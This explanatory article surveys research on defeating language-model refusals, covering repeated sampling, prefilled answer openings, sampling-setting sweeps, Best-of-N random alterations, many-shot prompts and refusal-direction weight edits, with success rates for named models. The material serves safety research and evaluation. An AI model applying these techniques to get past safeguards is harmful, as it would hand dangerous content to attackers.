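# How repeated sampling and very long contexts defeat language-model refusals, and which defences have been tested

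## How language models refuse, and what repeated tries and long inputs change

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is such a program with further training and a user interface. Part of that training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons, computer break-ins, harassment or fraud. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a harmful answer anyway. Many jailbreaks rely on wording, such as presenting the request as fiction or writing it in a rarely used language. An attacker can also send one request hundreds or thousands of times and keep any harmful answer, or surround the request with so much text that the safety training loses its usual effect.

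### Writing by repeated draws

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. The first tokens of an answer matter a great deal because every later token depends on them. An answer that begins as an apology will very probably continue as a refusal, and one that begins as a list of instructions will probably continue as instructions.

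Temperature controls how random each draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low value widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens and a high value narrows it. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer unless small numerical differences in the computation change it. At the values that services normally use, the same prompt gives different answers, and occasionally one starts with a low-probability token.

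The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. This includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation, any documents and the answer so far. Early open chat models could handle a few thousand tokens, while many current ones can handle the length of several books.

### How developers train a refusal

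Before safety training, a model will answer most harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 330 such requests. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the safety-trained chat version gave none.

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests with ideal answers and adjust the model's weights, its numerical parameters, to make those answers more probable. For a harmful request, the ideal answer is a refusal. In the second, preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers in which one ranks above the other, or it writes its own answers and a separate scoring model rewards or penalises them, which is a form of reinforcement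 learning.

Supervised training and preference training seem to affect refusals differently. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, supervised training alone improved the phrasing of refusals but left one model refusing 40.5% of harmless prompts. Preference training cut that to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt, though in worse Hausa, because comparing two answers does not specifically reward fluency. The choice of training examples also matters. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), preference training toward refusals written by people made the model refuse too much and forget other skills, while training toward refusals it had generated itself had neither effect.

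*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI trained o3 to comply or refuse depending on the apparent intent of the request, but trained GPT-5 to keep its output within a safety policy. In the reinforcement stage for GPT-5, the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A severely harmful answer therefore gets no reward however useful it is, while a refusal that points to a safe alternative can get some. A model trained this way may answer a borderline request with generalities, which makes refusals harder to count.

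A model that refuses outright usually does so in its first words. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases of apology or inability in 96.1% of cases, and that Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, a Google model, opened with a single such phrase in 96.7%. They attribute this to the two stages of training. People who write example refusals refuse at once, because an answer that starts to help with a crime and then breaks off would be odd. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there are rarely any harmful openings to penalise. The model therefore gets little practice in either stage at recovering from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues call the result shallow alignment, meaning safety training that changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer.

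### The refusal direction

A language model computes next-token probabilities by passing the prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called hidden activations, for every token position. Each list is a vector in a space with one dimension per number, and some properties of a text correspond to directions in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and averaged the activations of each group, at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a candidate vector for each layer and position. On separate instructions they then checked which candidate best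 switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, with little other change in the model's behaviour. The winner, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. For any activation $x$, the part that lies along it is the projection

$$\operatorname{proj}_{\hat{r}}(x) = (\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{r}.$$

The number in brackets measures how far the activation points toward the side of the harmful instructions. Arditi and colleagues subtracted this projection from every activation in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the models then answered harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the original vector had the opposite effect, and one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga. The direction therefore has a causal effect on whether a model refuses.

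Describing refusal as a single direction is still a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work that separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it complies. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models by three methods each, and every method changed the refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes its readings at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B and four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B. A reading along a refusal direction is therefore specific to one model,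 layer and token position.

### Benchmarks, judges and success rates

To compare attacks, researchers use fixed lists of harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings that the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful instructions for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a list of 510 behaviours in seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Of these, 110 come with an image and 100 with a passage of supporting text. In a small check, one HarmBench author searched Google and found answers to half of 20 AdvBench requests but to none of 20 HarmBench requests with supporting text, so a successful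 attack on an AdvBench request may help a criminal much less than one on a HarmBench request of this kind.

A judge, which can be a person, a model or a rule, then decides whether an answer counts as harmful. HarmBench mostly uses a specially trained version of Llama 2 13B and counts a clear attempt as a success, even if, for example, the computer code in the answer would not run. A cruder rule searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by the phrase rule and 2.7% by a language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The team read 50 selected answers from one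 model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

A judge with good overall accuracy can mislead too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that both give in to half of all requests, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge overcounts how often one system gives in and undercounts it for the other, so the rates appear to be 60% and 46%.

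An attempt is one prompt sent and one answer sampled. The attack success rate (ASR) for one attempt is the share of test requests for which that single answer succeeds. ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts, is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. For example, an ASR@100 of 50% means that half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts, but it does not show how many of those answers were harmful. Both rates depend on the per-attempt success probability, which differs from request to request. Estimating ASR@N from a limited number of samples is a separate problem.

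The two rates can move independently. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 decoding settings. The rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 increased with temperature. More randomness lowered the success probability of many requests but raised that of others from almost zero, and a small probability per try gives a much larger chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

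### Who can do what

A user of a chat service can do little more than type messages and upload files. The company sets the temperature and the system prompt. It may also run a safety classifier that flags harmful exchanges, which can be a separate model or a small component that reads the main model's activations. The company can also block an account that sends the same request a thousand times.

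A developer with access through an API, which lets other programs call the model, can automate the attempts, write the system prompt, fill the context window and often set the temperature. Some APIs also allow prefilling, where the developer writes the opening tokens of the answer and the model continues from them. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered this for Claude. Safety filters may also be optional. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) switched off the Gemini API's filter for their tests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

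Anyone with a model's weights, which are public for open models, faces none of these limits and can also edit the model. Arditi and colleagues altered weights so that the model could no longer represent its refusal direction. On 159 HarmBench requests, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2%, against 7.0% before the edit. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Someone who holds the weights can leave that prompt out.

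An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by opening web pages, reading mail or running code. Someone without an account can also put text into an agent's context window by writing a page or message that the agent reads. That person cannot set the temperature or prefill an answer and usually never sees the result, but can write at length and leave copies wherever agents are likely to find them.

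### Attempts and length of context

Each kind of access has its own limits on the number of attempts and the length of the context, and a single short test uses almost none of what either limit allows.

If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, a single try will end without a harmful answer 99 times in 100. Over 90 independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer rises to about 60%, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate. They also tested 50 AdvBench requests, in their original wording, on Llama 2-7B-Chat at temperature 0.8, the default of a common program for running open models. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 answers per request, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at roughly 42%. HarmBench's standard procedure would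 miss this because it takes one answer per prompt at temperature 0. That saves computing time but removes the randomness that repeated tries rely on.

Varying the request widens the gap between one try and many. Hughes and colleagues got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for 0.6% of HarmBench requests when they asked once in plain words, and for 78% when they tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request.

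Repeating a short prompt can't show how a model would respond to a long one. A model's distribution over its first token depends on the whole prompt, so a model that reliably refuses a one-sentence request may still comply when the same sentence comes at the end of a very long text. The experiment with 100 answers per request, for instance, used a context length of 2,048 tokens, so it didn't test very long prompts. An attacker can also combine long prompts with repeated attempts. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with example dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. When Hughes and colleagues added it to their altered requests, the number of attempts they needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274.

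## Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Drawing many answers to one request helps an attacker only if some of them are not refusals. In a model with shallow alignment, where safety training has changed little beyond the first few tokens, whether an answer is a refusal depends largely on how it opens. If it opens with something other than a refusal, either by chance or because someone wrote the opening (prefilling), it will continue much as it would in a model without safety training. Qi and colleagues proposed this explanation in June 2024 and tested it on Llama 2 and early Gemma models. Later papers have tried prefilling on newer models, offered a theory of why training stays shallow, and found failures that the opening of an answer cannot explain.

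### Where a safety-trained model differs from its base model

A model's probability of writing a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$ whose first token is $y_1$,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y_1\mid x)\times\pi(y_{>1}\mid x,y_1),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities and $y_{>1}$ for everything after the first token. Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1. Such a model never gives the harmful answer when a user simply asks, and always completes it once the first token is in place.

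To see how close real models come to this, they measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, at each token position $k$:

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The divergence is zero when the safety-trained ("aligned") model and its base model give identical probabilities. It grows as the aligned model shifts probability onto tokens that are unlikely under the base model. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, if the base model gives a refusing token 10% and the aligned model gives it 99%, the divergence is about 2.2 (with natural logarithms). If they give a token 55% and 50%, it is about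 0.005.

The answers came from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one for each of the 330 harmful requests in the team's benchmark, HEx-PHI. Both models were given the same text, so $D_k$ compares their next-token predictions after $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer. It doesn't measure how often either model would produce that answer. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

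The shrinking gap between base and chat models over the course of an answer doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because chat training also changes tone and format. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found the same pattern outside safety settings. Better evidence that refusals depend on the first few tokens comes from changing how an answer begins and judging what follows.

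### Writing the opening for the model

Qi and colleagues first tested base models by starting their answers with one of five short refusing phrases. Depending on the phrase, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B. The longest phrase, an apology followed by a statement of inability, worked best in both models. It made them about as safe as their chat versions, which gave harmful answers 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time with no phrase added.

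Nobody had trained these base models to refuse, but they had learnt from ordinary text that someone who declines a request doesn't usually go on to fulfil it. A developer could therefore get most of the measured safety by making answers likely to start with a refusal, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. The test shows that this shortcut would work, and the KL profile is evidence that training had this effect.

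The stock openings of Llama-2-7B-Chat are consistent with refusals depending on the first few tokens. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the model's refusals of 50 AdvBench requests, and every one began with the same token. A model with such uniform openings has few ways to start a refusal, though a response that starts differently may still be one.

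Qi and colleagues ran the reverse test by starting the chat model's answer to each request with the first tokens of a prepared harmful answer and letting the model continue. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to close to zero percent of requests. The rate rose to 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens.

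Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of the outputs did not count as harmful. Strict scoring may explain part of this, since GPT-4 rated each output from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful. Some continuations may also have returned to a refusal or become useless. The chat model was therefore less extreme than the two-factor example, with a second factor closer to one half than to 1. The team left the system prompt empty, which generally raises attack success rates.

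Further fine-tuning gave a third piece of evidence. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients, which determine how far training moves the weights, were largest for the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

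These percentages are out of date, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the Gemma models from early 2024, and developers have since changed both their models and their safety training. The tests are still useful because later teams have repeated versions of them.

### Changing only the sampling settings

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang and colleagues had already shown that an attacker could undo the refusals of open models by changing the sampling settings, without writing the opening of the response or changing the request or the weights. Besides temperature, their method varies $k$ in top-k sampling, which keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and $p$ in top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

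Qi and colleagues reran the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a blank system prompt, using 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1, nine values of top-k and 20 values of top-p. They drew one answer per setting and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful answer to each request. The attack succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests and on 84.3% of those in Huang and colleagues' own list, MaliciousInstruct.

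Shallow alignment offers a straightforward explanation. Different settings change how often the response starts with a token other than the usual refusing one, and after that the model may continue without refusing. But the attack also tries each request many times. Varying the settings one at a time gives 49 of them, so the result is close to an ASR@49. Chouldechova and colleagues later tested 49 settings and found that the success rate for a single attempt hardly changed at most of them, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of the settings came from repetition.

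### Prefilling in newer open-weight models

The largest test of prefilling so far comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026) covers 50 models whose weights are public, including models from the Llama 3 and 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS, Kimi and GLM families. The main benchmark, ClearHarm, has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

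The team compared 23 kinds of opening. Some simply agreed to help, others imitated another kind of text, and some disrupted the wording with scrambled or irrelevant characters. Another language model, with its refusals removed, wrote most of the openings. Each kind had five variants per request, so an attacker using them all had 115 tries at each request. The comparison without prefilling also allowed 115 tries, so that the benefit of repetition would not be mistaken for a benefit of prefilling. Two judge models scored each answer without seeing the prefilled words, and an answer counted as a success only if both scored it highly.

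Simply repeating a request was enough to get harmful answers from some models. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests within 115 ordinary tries, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most consistently. Prefilling the opening of the answer raised the rates in every model family. The most effective type of opening, tried in five variants, succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. With all 115 openings, the rate approached 100% for nearly every model. The exception among the large recent models was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, at 75%.

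Within most model families, the attack's success rate barely changed with model size, and in one Qwen3 reasoning series it rose as the models got bigger. This fits the view that shallow refusals come from how developers train a model, and that adding parameters cannot fix them.

How often an opening succeeds depends heavily on its content. Across six recent model configurations, a generic agreement to help succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, even with five variants to choose from. An agreement that named the request reached 47.1%, and the most effective kind of opening reached 73.7%. If safety depended only on whether the answer began with a refusal, these openings should have worked about equally well, since none of them is a refusal. Newer models can evidently recover from some of these openings.

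Models that write out their reasoning before answering failed differently. Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefilled words at the start of that reasoning. In the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi reasoning models, the harmful material then appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers still counted these responses as successful attacks because the harmful material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. A service that hides the reasoning from its users would expose less harmful material to them than the reported success rates suggest.

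GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, resisted much better when its reasoning stage stayed in place. For the 120-billion-parameter version, all 115 openings together succeeded on 25% of requests. Bypassing the reasoning and prefilling the final answer raised this to at least 99%. It also cut the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%, but that loss may matter less for most of the study's harmful requests, which called for facts more than long reasoning. A modest amount of work produced an opening tailored to GPT-OSS that left the reasoning stage in use and still succeeded on 92.2% of requests, while lowering the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

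All of these rates come from automated judges. The researchers checked some answers by hand and found that the judges had made a few errors in both directions. They did not verify whether the harmful answers were factually correct or test highly technical requests. The results show that prefilling reliably removes refusals, but they provide less evidence about how much the answers would help a skilled attacker.

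### Which services allow prefilling

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to control an answer's format and to keep Claude in character during role play. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 return an error when a request ends with a partly written answer. On a user forum for Databricks, a data platform that resells Claude through its own API, cormierjohn described the same error with Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*.

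Struppek and colleagues noted in early 2026 that several providers' APIs still supported prefilling. Providers also cannot restrict it for someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Blocking prefilled answers removes the quickest way to get past an opening refusal, but it doesn't change the model. If the model has even a small chance of starting its answer without refusing, a user who sends the request enough times will eventually get such an opening.

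### Why training stays shallow

Developers train a model on whole refusals, so the training could in principle change its behaviour at every position. The previous explanations, that people refuse at once and that models rarely practise recovering from a harmful start, concern the training examples. Gu and colleagues add a reason based on the training objective. Preference training usually penalises a model for moving too far from its starting version, which protects its other abilities. Since early tokens shape everything after them, changing only those tokens can produce refusals while keeping the penalty small.

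A more formal explanation appeared in June 2026. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of language models to carry on in the direction a text has already taken. They call this autoregressive consistency. In its exact form, it requires that for every request $x$ and paired answer $y$ in the safety-training data, and for any positive $\epsilon$ however small, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model always satisfies

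$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon.$$

Once enough of the answer is in place, the base model predicts each next token with near certainty, whether the answer is harmful or a refusal.

The link to training is easiest to see in supervised fine-tuning. The training loss for a token with probability $q$ is $-\log q$, and its gradient with respect to the token's raw score has size $1-q$. That size is 0.99 for a correct token with a probability of 1%, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. Training therefore mostly changes the first words of a refusal, which are unlikely under the base model, because the later words are already likely once the first ones are in place.

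Lyu and colleagues turn this intuition into a bound that also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. They assume that the raw scores change no faster than some constant $C$ as the weights change. At every position after $t_c$, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is then smaller than

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

The first update therefore barely changes the model's predictions at late positions. Those predictions remain almost certain, so the second update barely changes them either, and the same reasoning applies for a fixed number of updates. The late predictions end up close to the base model's, which is what shallow alignment means.

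The proof assumes that the gradients and the curvature of the model's predictions stay within fixed limits, and that each update stays below a maximum size, which shrinks as the number of updates grows. The theorem therefore covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance. It does not rule out that longer training or larger updates would affect later tokens.

The most demanding assumption is near-certainty. Lyu and colleagues checked it on the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token in the given text rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off without approaching 1. The researchers argue that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do, and say the result supports a "soft" version of their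 assumption.

That difference affects what the bound implies. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is about 0.14, so the bound restricts late gradients. With $\epsilon=0.5$ the factor is exactly 1, and the bound no longer implies that they shrink. The simpler calculation for supervised fine-tuning still gives a late token half the pull of a very unlikely early one. So the measurements go in the direction the theory predicts, but the theorem doesn't explain why the drop after the first few tokens is as steep as Qi and colleagues found.

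The theory also predicts that a harmful passage anywhere in a response can lead to more harmful text, because a model tends to continue the text so far. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued harmfully on more than 75% of requests when a short harmful passage was inserted at a random point in a refusal. An explanation based only on the first tokens would not predict that a model can fail even after a long and proper refusal.

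*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a competing account, in which the shape of the training loss favours early tokens whatever the examples contain, because early tokens affect all later predictions and later ones depend on longer chains of computation. If that were the main cause, new examples alone should do little for late positions. Yet when Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that returned to a refusal after a harmful start, the model diverged more from the base model at positions well beyond the first tokens. This result fits better with Lyu and colleagues' account, in which late positions change little because ordinary refusals make them predictable.

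Left-to-right writing cannot be the whole cause either. Diffusion language models fill in tokens across the answer over a series of steps and need not write the beginning first. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) examined two of them, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B, and found that refusal words appeared mostly within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. The early positions are unsurprising, because the researchers looked for phrases that usually open a refusal. The early timing is more informative, because it suggests that a refusal can be determined early even when the model doesn't write in order.

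Not every safety-trained model has the profile that Qi and colleagues found. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow alignment as the normal state of current models, but its own trained model diverges most around the point where its assessment of the conversation ends and its decision begins. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that training a model to reason about safety also kept its divergence high over later tokens. Shallow alignment thus seems to be a common result of particular training methods, and developers can change it.

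The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds the evidence compatible with the idea that some training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge or reasoning. It cautions that this evidence doesn't show that later training affects only style, or that all of a model's safety is a filter added at the end.

### A simple model of repeated attempts

The first-token explanation becomes easier to apply with a small calculation. This is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one has fitted it to a real model. Let $r$ be the chance that an answer opens with a refusal, and $h$ the chance that it turns out harmful when it opens any other way. If answers that open with a refusal are never harmful, the per-attempt success probability is

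$$p=(1-r)\times h.$$

The chance of at least one harmful answer in $N$ independent attempts is then $1-(1-p)^N$.

| Chance of a refusing opening, $r$ | Chance of harm after another opening, $h$ | One attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.08% | 7.7% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.9999 | 0.8 | 0.008% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% |

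A benchmark with 330 requests and one attempt at each would most likely record no harmful answers in any of these cases. With 1,000 attempts at one request, the first model fails more often than not and the second about one time in 20. Both open with a refusal equally often, so the gap comes entirely from what happens after the opening. Making refusals more consistent also helps, as the last row shows, but a model with $h=0.8$ that opens with something other than a refusal once in 10,000 tries still fails on most requests when an attacker makes 10,000 attempts at each.

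A small gap in a model's refusals could account for a high success rate over many tries. In the rerun of Huang and colleagues' attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests produced a harmful answer. If there were 49 attempts per request and every attempt at every request had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 1.6%. With $h$ at one half, roughly what the prefilling tests gave, the model would need to open with something other than a refusal only about 3% of the time. This is not an estimate of $r$, because requests and settings differ a good deal.

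Prefilling experiments don't measure $h$ directly, however, because they use openings that an attacker has chosen. A model sampling freely may instead begin with a question, a warning or a harmless general remark. FAR.AI's results show how much the choice of opening matters, and its rates also count the best of five variants. Prefilling with a well-chosen opening will therefore usually overstate the danger of a non-refusing opening that occurs by chance.

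The assumption that a refusing opening is always safe can err in the other direction. If such an answer has a chance $g$ of turning harmful later on, the probability becomes

$$p=(1-r)h+rg.$$

With $r=0.999$ and $h=0.8$, raising $g$ from 0 to just 0.001 more than doubles $p$ and raises the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts from 55% to about 83%. Lyu and colleagues showed that a model can leave a refusal when someone inserts harmful text into it. They didn't measure how often a model does so without inserted text, as it would have to under repeated sampling.

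### What this leaves open about long inputs

Repeated sampling plausibly works because random draws occasionally produce unusual first tokens, and shallow training leaves the model with a weak tendency to recover from them. This also explains why sampling settings matter, since they can make unusual openings more or less frequent.

The formula is much less informative about long prompts. Both $r$ and $h$ depend on everything in the model's context window, but the formula doesn't specify how they change when a request follows a hundred pages of text. The main tests by Qi, Struppek, Lyu and their colleagues altered the answer and kept the requests short. A long prompt might make a refusing opening less likely, perhaps because the harmful request has less influence on the model's activations. Or it might not affect the opening but make the model worse at recovering after an opening that doesn't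 refuse. Either change would raise the success rate, so we cannot distinguish them by counting harmful answers.

Autoregressive consistency gives at most a hint about why long prompts weaken refusals. If models tend to continue a pattern, a prompt full of compliant answers could make another compliant answer more likely. But Lyu and colleagues' theorem concerns how training changes late positions in an answer. It doesn't cover how many examples a prompt would need, or long documents that contain no examples of compliance. To separate the possible causes, researchers would have to measure how likely the model is to open with a refusal at several prompt lengths, then prefill the same opening at each length and measure how often the model recovers.

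## Sampling the same request many times

In the simplest repeated attack, the attacker sends the same request repeatedly and relies on random sampling to produce a different answer. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this turns a refusal into a different kind of answer. The study tested 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds, the numbers that initialise the random sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

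Larsen counted a request as flipped when its five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. The increase was largest for Llama, from 5.1% to 23.6%, and much smaller for Gemma, from 4.9% to 12.6%.

Flips can occur even at temperature 0, because small numerical differences in the computation sometimes change the answer. At that setting, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 17.6% of the requests, while Llama did so for 73.4%. The judge also added some noise, giving mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five answers matched exactly.

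Many flips are also only between a refusal and a partial answer. Across 20 answers per request, 24.9% of requests flipped, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. In a rough sorting by keywords, 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable, against 22% of the hacking requests. Much of the instability was therefore over whether to reproduce protected text.

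An attacker cares most about full compliance. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 pairs of model and request, about 13%. For the median pair among these, an attacker would expect to need only two tries. But 20 answers are too few to reliably detect low success probabilities. A request that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would produce 20 safe answers in a row 98% of the time, and so would usually look stable.

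In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly, without adding any attack text. The model gave a harmful answer to 46% of the requests within 50 tries and to 65% within 1,000.

A higher temperature helps the attacker only up to a point. In Beyer and colleagues' test, the success rate within 1,000 tries peaked near temperature 1 and then dropped sharply because the answers became incoherent. In Larsen's smaller test, fully compliant answers were rarest at temperature 1.0 (3.0%), even though that setting had the most flips.

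### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In Best-of-N jailbreaking, a method developed by Hughes and colleagues, a program applies a random combination of small alterations to a request, sends the altered request to the model and passes the answer to a judge. If the judge finds the answer harmful, the program stops. Otherwise it applies new random alterations to the original request and tries again, up to N attempts. It doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later alterations, and it needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities.

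For text, the program shuffles letters inside words, capitalises letters at random and replaces an occasional character, leaving the request readable to a person. For a model that accepts images, it draws the request as text in a picture and varies the font, size, colour and position of the text, and the coloured blocks behind it. For a model that accepts speech, it changes the speed, pitch and volume of a recording of the request and mixes in background sounds.

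Hughes and colleagues tested 159 HarmBench requests that need no supporting text and don't ask for copyrighted material. They allowed 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio, at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged the answers, with extra rules to throw out those that were very short or only restated the request.

The researchers then read every answer the judge had flagged and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. This standard is fairly lenient, although they report that most of the successful answers were comprehensive. Their checking could lower the measured success rate, because sampling stopped once the judge flagged an answer. If the researchers rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure even if it had attempts left.

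The success rates for text rose steadily with the number of attempts:

| Model | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 81% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 80% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 66% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 57% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 35% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 23% | 30% | 50% |

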